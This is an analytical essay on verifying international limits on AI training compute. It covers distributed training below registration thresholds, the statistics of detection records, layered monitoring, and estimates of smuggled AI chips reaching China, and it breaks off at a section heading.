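A search for large buildings would fail if a developer could train a large model without one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer whose sites each have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the level above which the agreement by Scher and colleagues requires registration. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and the run can last up to about two years. The last column of the table, which is not from Rahman, assumes that inspectors have an independent 1 per cent chance of finding each site during the run.

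| Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Sites | Accelerators | Chance of finding at least one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 2 | 32 | 2% |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 34 | 544 | 29% |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | about 75,000 | nearly 100% |

A 10^25 FLOP training run costs about three times as much when it is spread out as when it uses a single cluster. Rahman concludes that the extra cost would not stop a determined developer, and that existing technical countermeasures are insufficient.

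The largest runs are less threatening than conventional runs with the same FLOP count, because training across many small sites is inefficient. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-designed conventional run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The run would exceed a 10^26 FLOP limit without producing a model as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent.

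The estimates are also much better supported for the small runs in the table than for the large ones. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the compute of the 10^24 FLOP run but less than a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. Rahman derived the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel, but the largest simulated run has thousands.

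Spreading a run across more sites also creates more opportunities for discovery, because each site needs premises, equipment and maintenance, and anyone involved could report it. The chance of at least one report grows with the number of insiders, just as the chance of catching a violation grows with the number of chips inspectors sample.

If each insider has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the operation, the chance of at least one report is 18 per cent for 20 insiders and 63 per cent for 100. If each insider's chance is only 0.01 per cent, the chance of at least one report is less than 10 per cent even with 1,000 insiders. Detection therefore depends on the insiders' loyalty and fear as much as on their number. Their chances of reporting are also unlikely to be independent if they live under the same government, and many may not know what their site is part of.

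Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other non-state developers, but not against states. A chip registry with location verification rates high against non-state developers and medium against states. Rewards could make insiders more willing to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same model to violations of chip export controls.

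Large purchases can also expose a hidden cluster. Rahman estimates that matching the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B with small sites would take $441 million of hardware, and argues that authorities in a market economy could easily detect private spending on that scale. The $1.6 million purchase needed for 10^24 FLOP would be much less conspicuous.

Training more slowly on fewer sites would not reduce the developer's risk of discovery much. A run on half as many sites takes roughly twice as long, so if the risk builds up month by month at each site, the total stays about the same.

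Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the agreement by Scher and colleagues. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) previewed the findings in April and announced a change to the agreement that would also require owners to register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the limit. Both publications estimate that this would force a developer to use about five times as many sites. In the table's 10^25 FLOP example, that would mean 170 sites instead of 34, and the chance of finding at least one would rise from 29 to 82 per cent. MIRI's post says the cost would nearly double, while Rahman's paper says it would rise by roughly half.

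With this change, MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret, given whistleblowers, inspections and the initial search for chips. The post bases this partly on the network having "tens of thousands of nodes". Rahman's own figures are far lower, at 4,706 sites for a 10^26 FLOP training run and only two for a 10^24 FLOP run, the size at which the agreement bans training. MIRI's confidence seems reasonable for the largest runs but not for the smallest ones its agreement prohibits.

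Finding one site does not prove a violation either. A cluster of 16 H100s is legal under the agreement, and its owner could deny any connection to a larger run. Inspectors would have to link it to other sites, and Rahman is not certain they could. The last column of the table is therefore closer to the chance of finding a lead than of confirming a violation.

### When less compute is enough

The same satellites, inspectors and informants will detect a smaller share of violations under a stricter threshold. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 H100s, well above the smallest cluster that satellites can probably find. A 10^25 FLOP run of the same length needs only 3,200, and detection is doubtful at that size. Physical signs are almost useless for finding the 320 H100s needed for 10^24 FLOP.

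Better algorithms push a regime in this direction even if its instruments stay the same. Rahman cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability in the main phase of training falls by a factor of three each year. Rahman assumes a factor of 1.5 under a future agreement that restricts research. The table applies both rates to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, keeping training time at 90 days.

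| Cluster needed falls below | At 3 times less compute a year | At 1.5 times less compute a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s (mostly detectable) | 1.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 H100s (poorly detectable) | 3.2 years | 8.5 years |
| 100 H100s (hardly detectable) | 5.3 years | 14.2 years |

At the faster rate, a regime that could find almost every relevant cluster today might miss most of them in three years. Distributed training would also become more dangerous, because 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP now, and Rahman's two small sites would be enough to supply it. Restricting research would slow the decline in required compute, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open by how much.

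More efficient chips also make clusters harder to find, because satellites detect heat, not FLOP. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, while its power rises only from 237 to 395 MW. That would reduce the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 to 0.44 kW. At 0.44 kW each, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of the 10,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, and the cluster for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would draw only 14 MW.

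A regulator that keeps the threshold at 10^26 FLOP can report a high detection probability for years, but as algorithms improve, developers will be able to reach the same capability with runs too small to count as violations. Lowering the threshold makes those runs count as violations again, but it also lowers the reported detection probability. The figure might therefore fall because the regulator has kept up with better algorithms rather than because its inspectors have become worse.

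Astral Codex Ten expects verification between distrustful states to become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether small clusters are hard to find because of the methods researchers have proposed so far or because of a fundamental limit.

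## The no-undetected-training criterion

A regime meets the no-undetected-training criterion if no training run above the threshold goes undetected during a stated period. Supporters might cite years without catching anyone as evidence that a regime meets it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the regime was to detect a violation, since a regime that struggles to find small clusters could have the same record. Nobody has measured this probability for a real regime, so the calculations below use illustrative values.

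### Which runs, where and by when

The criterion is met if the regime detects every prohibited training run in time. The regulator knows how many runs it has detected but not how many took place.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Developers would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and undeclared or unmonitored runs above that amount would be illegal. Under such an agreement, the criterion might be, with invented numbers, that between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2030 the regime detected every undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP on covered chips in either country within 30 days of the run crossing that threshold.

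Each part of this definition excludes some training. A developer that uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for training, a quarter of it on consumer graphics cards, uses only 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP on covered chips and breaks no rule. Training by a Chinese company on rented chips in Malaysia is outside the territory, and Daley accepts that a real regime would need help from other countries that host chips. A run divided among several companies counts only if the agreement has a rule for adding up the parts.

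The criterion doesn't work without a deadline for detection. Suppose a defector reveals in 2035 that a company trained an illegal model in 2029. Without a deadline, that run would now count as detected, and the revelation would be recorded as a success rather than as proof of failure. Daley also gives a practical reason to want early detection: finding a run after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

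### Three explanations for a silent record

Suppose the regulator detects no prohibited run in those three years. There are three possible explanations:

- Nobody wanted to train a prohibited model.
- Somebody wanted to, but the risk of discovery deterred them.
- Somebody trained one, and the regime missed it.

A monitoring regime fails this criterion only if it misses a training run. If no developer wanted to break the rules, a regulator with no monitoring tools would also meet it. The regime deserves credit only for the runs it deterred, and counting those would require knowing what developers would have done without it. That is hard to find out, because a developer who considered cheating and decided against it has little reason to tell anyone.

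More than one explanation can be true at once. If ten developers consider a prohibited run, and the regime deters eight but fails to detect the two that go ahead, it has prevented most of the violations and still failed the criterion.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists three functions of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and building confidence by letting parties demonstrate their compliance. Successful deterrence makes detection harder to assess, because a regime that deterred everyone would have no violations from which to learn whether its instruments work.

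Deterrence also depends on what potential violators believe about the chance of detection, and they may be wrong. Suppose a secret run is worth $1 billion to a developer if it succeeds, and costs the developer $2 billion if the regime detects it. The run is worth attempting only if the developer thinks the chance of detection is below one third. A developer who believes it is 60 per cent won't try, even if the true figure is 10 per cent. The regulator would then record as few violations as one that actually detects 60 per cent of runs, but the deterrent could collapse as soon as a former inspector revealed the true figure.

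This makes it awkward to publish test results. Daley suggests that a trusted panel keep sensitive test methods secret but release its conclusions and their uncertainty. Releasing the conclusions would strengthen deterrence if the detection probability turned out to be high, but if it were low, the conclusions alone would be useful to a violator.

### What silent years are worth

A record with no detections cannot show whether everybody followed the rules or the regime missed a violator, but it can change how likely an undetected violator is. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody is breaking the rules every year, and that the regime has a 50 per cent chance each year of detecting such a violator.

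Of 1,000 hypothetical countries in this position, 100 have a violator. After three years, the regime has still detected nothing in 12.5 of those 100 on average (100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). It has also detected nothing in the 900 countries without a violator, assuming that investigators correctly dismiss false alarms. So 12.5 of the 912.5 countries with no detections have a violator, or about 1.4 per cent. If the yearly detection probability were 5 per cent, about 86 of the 100 violators would still be undetected, and the share with a violator would be 8.7 per cent.

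Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula:

chance of a violator after n silent years = π(1 − p)^n ÷ [π(1 − p)^n + (1 − π)]

Here π is the initial probability that a violator exists, and p is the yearly chance of detecting one. The table shows the result for π = 10 per cent.

| Yearly detection probability | After 1 silent year | After 3 silent years | After 10 silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
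| 5% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.01% | practically 0% |

One year without detections under a regime with a 50 per cent detection probability is more reassuring than ten years without detections under a regime with a 5 per cent detection probability.

The initial probability of a violation also matters, and rival states may disagree about it. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence in compliance as a level that a verifier might find sufficient. An observer who initially puts the probability of a violation at 10 per cent has that confidence before monitoring begins. One who starts at 50 per cent would need four years without a detection to reach it if the yearly detection probability is 50 per cent, and 43 years if it is 5 per cent.

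The formula is also optimistic in at least three ways.

Counting each year without a detection as new evidence of compliance assumes that the regime gets a new chance to detect a violation every year. If a violator trains one model in 90 days, stops and leaves no evidence behind, the regime has only one chance. If that chance is 50 per cent and the regime detects nothing, the probability of a past violation falls from 10 to 5.3 per cent and stays there, however many years pass without a detection.

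It also assumes that the regime could eventually detect any violation. Suppose a fifth of violators use a method that the regime can never detect. Of the 100 violators in the example, 20 would never be found, so the probability could never fall below 20 ÷ 920, or about 2.2 per cent. After three years without a detection, with a 50 per cent annual chance of detecting each of the other violators, it would be 3.2 per cent instead of 1.4. A single instrument could have a blind spot of roughly this size. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, their test still missed 13 per cent of runs under one disguise after a day. If the test never caught those runs and the regime had no other way to find them, the probability could not fall below about 1.4 per cent.

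Finally, the formula ignores the possibility that new violators appear. Suppose that in each year without a violator there is a 1 per cent chance that one appears. If the yearly detection probability is 50 per cent, three years without a detection lower the probability that a violator exists from 10 to 2.3 per cent. If it is only 5 per cent, the probability that a violator exists rises to 11.2 per cent over the same period and eventually levels off at about 19 per cent. An observer of this weaker regime should therefore become more suspicious as years pass without a detection.

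### How many violations silence allows

An observer who doesn't want to choose an initial probability can ask how many violations could have taken place without the record becoming implausible. If N violations occurred and the regime had an independent chance p of detecting each one, the chance that it detected none is (1 − p)^N. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the largest N for which this chance is at least 5 per cent:

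upper bound = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded down, or roughly 3 ÷ p when p is small

| Chance of detecting each violation | Most violations compatible with no detections |
|---|---|
| 5% | 58 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 |

The upper bound is not an estimate of how many violations took place. A regime with a 10 per cent detection probability and a clean record may have missed 28 violations or none, and an observer can't tell from the record alone which is more likely. Ruling out even a single violation at this level of confidence requires a detection probability above 95 per cent.

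The number of hidden chips can give a tighter bound on undetected runs than the silent record does. About 32,000 H100s can complete twelve 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP in three years. If analysts could show that no more than 64,000 H100-equivalents were hidden, those chips could have completed at most 24 such runs, fewer than the 28 the silent record allows. With the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, the limit would be about 380 runs, so the silent record would give the tighter bound.

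The calculation fails if the regime tends to miss violations for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one state has found a method the regime cannot detect and uses it every time. The chance of detecting no violations would then be at least 20 per cent, however many runs that state carried out. Because this is above 5 per cent, no number of violations could be ruled out.

### Choosing the weaker route

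So far p has been a single number, but a violator can usually choose between training secretly at a monitored site and training at an undeclared one. Suppose a regime monitors 95 per cent of accelerators, detects 99 per cent of prohibited runs on them, and detects 10 per cent of prohibited runs elsewhere. The weighted average is:

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 10% = 94.6%

This would be the detection probability for a violator who picked chips at random. A violator who knows the regime would train outside it and face a detection probability of 10 per cent. By the formula above, a clean record would then be compatible with 28 violations instead of one.

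Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about regimes in general. They divide verification into subgoals, such as accounting for the use of known data centres and showing that there are no hidden ones. A violator trying to avoid detection will target the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the regime's overall detection probability is roughly the probability for that subgoal.

The average can also mislead a regulator who is deciding what to improve:

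| Improvement | Weighted average | Detection probability on the weaker route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 10% |
| Detection at monitored sites rises from 99% to 99.9% | 95.4% | 10% |
| Coverage rises from 95% to 99% | 98.1% | 10% |
| Detection elsewhere rises from 10% to 30% | 95.6% | 30% |

Raising coverage improves the average most, but it only helps against a deliberate violator if too few unmonitored chips remain for a prohibited run. One per cent of the world's 20.2 million chips would still be enough for several runs of 10^26 FLOP. Better detection outside the regime barely changes the average but triples the risk to the violator.

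Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a regime unable to find hidden facilities "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". They don't conclude that researchers should work only on finding hidden facilities, because progress on that may be harder than on the other tasks. If it costs fifty times as much to raise the chance of detecting training in hidden facilities by one percentage point as it does in monitored ones, a regulator may reasonably do some of both, but should still judge the result by whichever chance of detection is lower.

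The rule of the weakest route has exceptions. A company that crosses the threshold because it miscounted its FLOP hasn't chosen a route, so the average is a fair guide to whether the regime would detect the violation. Cost can also push a violator towards the riskier route. At $30,000 per H100, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, the chips for a hidden 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would cost almost $1 billion. A company that already owns enough chips in a declared data centre might prefer to train there and risk detection, though a government probably wouldn't.

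A violator can also combine routes. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer does 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP of undeclared training in a known data centre and the same amount at a hidden site. Neither part exceeds the threshold, but together they do. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as halving the limit each time they split a verification goal into two. If a goal is split twice, each part has a limit of 0.25 × 10^26 FLOP. This makes the search for hidden sites harder, because a site could then be in breach with only 8,000 H100s, fewer than the 10,000 at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider facilities mostly detectable.

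### Layers that multiply and layers that fail together

A violator can choose between routes, but has to get past every check on the chosen one. Additional checks, or layers, therefore help. If they are independent:

chance that every layer misses = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × ...

Baker and colleagues propose six layers that they call "largely independent": security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 98.4 per cent.

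But several of these layers could share a weakness. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence sources all depend on people who know about the violation. A state that picks loyal staff for a secret project, or frightens them into silence, weakens all three layers at once. If these three in effect work as one, the regime has four layers and a detection probability of 94 per cent.

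The technical layers could also fail together. They rely on locks built into chips or servers, or on records that follow each chip from the factory, to find hidden clusters. A state that hid a stock of older chips before the agreement began might avoid all of these, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips are hard to track this way. Only the personnel layers of the six-layer regime would then remain, and if they act as a single layer, the detection probability is 50 per cent.

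A regulator can include such weaknesses in the calculation by estimating the chance c that a single cause disables every layer:

detection probability = (1 − c) × (1 − chance that every layer misses otherwise)

If c is 20 per cent, six otherwise independent layers would have a detection probability of 79 per cent instead of 98 per cent. Adding a hundred more layers with the same weakness could not raise it above 80 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent corresponds to the undetectable fifth that kept the Bayesian probability from falling below 2.2 per cent.

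Some experimental evidence suggests that instruments share weaknesses. The chip counters tested by Rahman and Tajdari and the current probe tested by Gargiulo and Kulp measure different things, but the same type of disguise was the hardest for both to detect. A verifier who multiplied their miss rates would underestimate the chance that both miss.

Dependence can also help the verifier if avoiding one layer makes a violator more visible to another. In small-scale tests, for example, the disguises that worked best against the power meter of Kimpson and colleagues required much more compute. A violator who used them would need more chips, so inspectors who sample chips would have a better chance of finding one that took part. The two layers together would then do better than the multiplication suggests.

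### What a detected violation means

Suppose the regime finds a prohibited run after years of finding none. The regulator will take this as proof that monitoring works and critics as proof that deterrence failed, and both can be right. What the discovery implies about other, undetected runs depends on the detection probability.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that violations are rare, with an average of 0.1 over the period, and a 10 per cent chance that they are common, with an average of 5. Violations happen independently of each other, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. The table shows how many undetected runs the observer should expect.

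| Chance of detecting each run | Expected undetected runs after no detections | Expected undetected runs after one detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A regime that detects only 10 per cent of violations is very unlikely to find one if violations are rare. Finding one suggests that violations are common and that the regime has missed several. A regime that detects 90 per cent and finds one has probably found the only one, so the discovery is mostly good news. An observer who already knew how common violations were would learn nothing from either discovery about how many violations went undetected.

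If a power meter flagged the run on the second day, the regime worked as intended, but if a journalist discovered it a year later, every instrument had missed it and the regulator should lower its estimate of the detection probability. The response to the run matters too, because a regime that catches a developer and does nothing may have met the detection deadline while encouraging others to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would deter violations.

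Many findings will be less clear than this. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, from requests for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary shutdowns. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state cannot commit a serious violation through many ambiguous ones. They note that verifiers could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, or presume that it conceals one.

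An ambiguous finding is neither a detection nor an absence of evidence until somebody resolves it. Evidence that is five times as likely if there is a violator would raise the probability that there is one from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent. A regulator with forty such cases open could still report no confirmed violations.

The standard of proof can therefore change how successful a regime appears. A reader's comment on Larsen's post quotes an estimate by the AI Futures Project that, before an agreement, China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The comment gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 40 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. Some of that diversion might well arouse suspicion, and it would count as undetected only if detection requires more than suspicion.

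### The case for the criterion

The best argument for the no-undetected-training criterion is that it describes the outcome the regime exists to achieve. A regulator could report high coverage, low latency and thousands of inspections while a rival state trained a prohibited model undetected. The other measures matter only because improving them makes undetected training less likely.

A claim that the criterion was met can also be proved false. A defector, a leaked model or documents released by a new government could show years later that a training run had escaped detection. Such a discovery would be especially useful if the regulator had been overconfident. If the regulator put the probability of detection at 95 per cent and the first known violation went undetected, then either the 5 per cent chance of a miss came up or the estimate was too high.

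But the absence of such disclosures is weak evidence that no violation escaped detection. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an undetected violation becomes public within ten years. If none is disclosed in that time, the 1.4 per cent probability from the earlier example falls to 1.0 per cent, and the 8.7 per cent falls to 6.3. These are small reductions after ten years, and by then it would be too late to respond to a model trained at the start of that period.

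The criterion has further problems as a pass mark. A regime fails whether it misses one run slightly above the threshold or a hundred runs at ten times the threshold. The criterion could also discourage inspectors from looking for old violations, because finding one after the deadline would turn the regulator's pass into a fail.

Requiring proof that no training went undetected would also give opponents of an agreement an argument they could never lose. Daley points out that whoever can present every hypothetical evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable has the political advantage. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from seismology. "We will not prove the negative",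 he writes of AI, and he asks instead for monitoring that detects serious cheating early enough to respond.

The criterion could be turned into a performance standard, such as a 90 per cent chance of detecting within 30 days any training run above 10^26 FLOP, whichever route the violator chooses. Regulators could be held to this standard even when there are no violations, if someone can estimate the detection probability. Having no undetected training would remain the goal, and proof that a run had escaped detection would be a reason to revise the estimate.

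A regulator could then report honestly on a period with no confirmed violations. For the regime with 99 per cent detection inside and 10 per cent outside, it might announce that it had confirmed no prohibited runs in three years, that forty alarms remained unresolved, and that this record was consistent with up to 28 runs at undeclared sites.

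## Estimating violations that nobody saw

The US ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, is the closest real case of a compute control whose failures are mostly hidden. Prosecutors and journalists have found some of the smuggled shipments, and researchers have tried to estimate the rest. A regulator trying to estimate how many prohibited training runs had escaped detection would face the same problem with far less data.

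### From alleged cases to a total

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It starts from twelve alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, mostly from indictments and press investigations, and leaves out diversions known to have failed. Together the twelve cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

| Alleged case | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
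| Servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore | 111,000 | 39% |
| The other ten cases | about 30,000 | 11% |

In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors accuse several employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary that passed them on to China. The Megaspeed entry is weaker because it consists of about 50,000 chips that the company imported but that Nvidia could not find when it checked the data centres. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips.

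Feldgoise told Tavenner that the known cases set a minimum for the total volume of smuggling. Epoch AI is more careful and treats the 282,000 as neither a floor nor a ceiling, since courts have yet to test most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It therefore discounts the figure before scaling it up:

1. It gives the two largest cases their own ranges. Between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did.
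2. It assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80 per cent accurate overall, with a 90 per cent interval of 61 to 94 per cent.
3. It divides the result by the detection rate, which here means the share of smuggled computing capacity that has come to public attention.

Using the middle of each range gives a rough estimate. Three quarters of the Supermicro capacity, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Eighty per cent of that is 153,000, and dividing by Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 per cent gives about 610,000. The full model draws a value at random from every range, many thousands of times, and gives a lower median of 530,000.

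The detection rate matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| Assumed detection rate | Total implied by all 282,000 alleged | Total implied by the discounted 153,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for this part of its estimate runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate produces nearly the same range, as the last column shows. The numerator is based on years of court records and investigative reporting, but most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

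### A detection rate borrowed from tax evasion

Epoch AI based its median of 25 per cent partly on detection rates for two other crimes, which it puts at 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It considers both crimes a better comparison for chip smuggling than drug smuggling is, partly because finding a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment. Once investigators catch a repeat offender, the company's accounts can reveal years of earlier sales.

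Epoch AI gives two ranges for the rate. The main text has a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, and a footnote has 10 to 60 per cent. The medians are almost identical, so the central estimate barely depends on which range the model used. But with no other adjustments, the smallest plausible total would be 350,000 under the first range and 470,000 under the second.

Chip smuggling may be harder to detect than tax evasion. A tax authority starts with a list of taxpayers and can demand their records. BIS, the agency that enforces export controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Chinese law and a bilateral agreement also reportedly limit its investigations inside China. But some things make smuggling easier to detect: accelerators have serial numbers,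 few companies make them, and many journalists are looking for smuggled ones. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger.

A detection rate based on cases can also differ greatly from one based on chips. Suppose there were 100 smuggling schemes, two of 126,000 H100-equivalents each and 98 of 3,000 each. If investigators found both large schemes and ten small ones, they would have detected 12 per cent of the schemes but 52 per cent of the capacity. The schemes they found would total 282,000 H100-equivalents, the same as those in Epoch AI's case file. Dividing that by 12 per cent would give an estimate of 2.35 million, more than four times the true total of 546,000.

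The rate for a given year also changes as more cases become public. Prosecutors may keep an investigation secret for months, and Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on the Supermicro shipments and the indictment. A low count of cases from late 2025 might therefore mean only that the charges are not yet public.

Researchers can sometimes measure a detection rate instead of borrowing one, if scrutiny suddenly increases for reasons unrelated to the offence. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. Economists compared the frauds revealed at those companies with those revealed at similar companies that had kept their auditors. The same method could work for chips. If ordinary checks find missing chips at 2 per cent of cloud companies, and a more thorough inspection of a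 random group finds them at 6 per cent, ordinary checks detect at most a third of the companies with missing chips. The rate would be lower still if the thorough inspection also missed some.

### Counting sellers instead of shipments

Epoch AI based its second estimate on the resale market inside China. Smugglers have to find buyers there for most of their chips, and since selling the chips is legal in China, sellers advertise fairly openly. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The following month, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11.

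The calculation is simple:

smuggled chips per year = number of sellers × chips sold by each per year ÷ share of chips that go through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers of smuggled chips, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, which gives 117,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and the rest go directly to their users, which raises the total to about 143,000. But the assumed ranges are wide enough that the number passing through sellers alone could be anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million.

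Epoch AI adjusted its model for 2025 because the market changed during the year. In April the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules, and demand for smuggled chips rose. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China in the next three months, almost $400 million of it through a single company. Epoch AI allowed for sellers of that size by raising the top of its range for those months to a rate of 40,000 chips a year.

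For both years together, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods by repeatedly drawing one value from each and averaging them, giving more weight to the one based on alleged cases. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's.

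Epoch AI points out that averaging raises the median and narrows the interval. The combined median is higher than the weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000, which is below 615,000 because the lower figure has more weight. This happens because both distributions have long upper tails, so a single very high draw pulls the average up. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom for the first method and ten times for the second, but less than six times for the combination. That extra precision is justified only if the errors in the two methods are unrelated, and the methods share some of their evidence. Five of the twelve alleged cases also appear in the table of resale evidence, and Supermicro servers feature prominently in the *Financial Times* report. If the press has overlooked an entire type of smuggling, both estimates will probably be too low.

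### Three estimates with shared inputs

Two other groups have published estimates, and all three look reassuringly close. The table gives medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Both years, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | about 140,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
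| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, takes its 2024 figure from CNAS and models 2025 with a similar simulation. Epoch AI took both its 2024 range for the number of sellers and its usual range for sales per seller from CNAS. CNAS based its range for the number of sellers mainly on the *Wall Street Journal*'s count of 70, which it assumed could be half or double the truth. An error in that count would affect all three estimates.

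Much of the remaining difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI's total is about 23 per cent higher in chips but 47 per cent higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the faster Blackwell generation.

CNAS ran one check of its own by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. If the other listings had similar stock, the total would be roughly 100,000 GPUs. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable, since some listings may be fake and few sellers stated their stock, so they are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

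These estimates show that extrapolating from known cases can mislead, because the first cases that investigators found were small and were a poor guide to the ones they found later. In October 2023 the same CNAS researchers put a 50 per cent chance on more than 12,500 chips being smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their later median for that year was eleven times as high. In the later model, CNAS considered it almost certain that small sellers were active, but gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were also placing larger orders through low- to mid-tier cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia. By the end of 2025, two very large buyers outside China accounted for 89 per cent of the capacity in Epoch AI's table.

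ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose just as suddenly, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000, after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, although the smuggling itself had not changed.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) covers news since April. It reports that Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies any smuggling. If Megaspeed did not smuggle chips, its case should be removed from the table, which lowers the rough calculation above from about 610,000 to 430,000. Grunewald, one of the CNAS researchers, also cites a report in *The Information* that shipments through Chinese companies brought about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Some of these may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If none do, and the shipments date from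 before 2026, Epoch AI's table left out more chips than it included.

Trade statistics are a more independent source because using them requires no assumed detection rate or count of sellers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case. Some of the gap may not come from smuggling, since countries often record goods in transit differently, and the comparison covers only one route.

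### What two overlapping lists reveal

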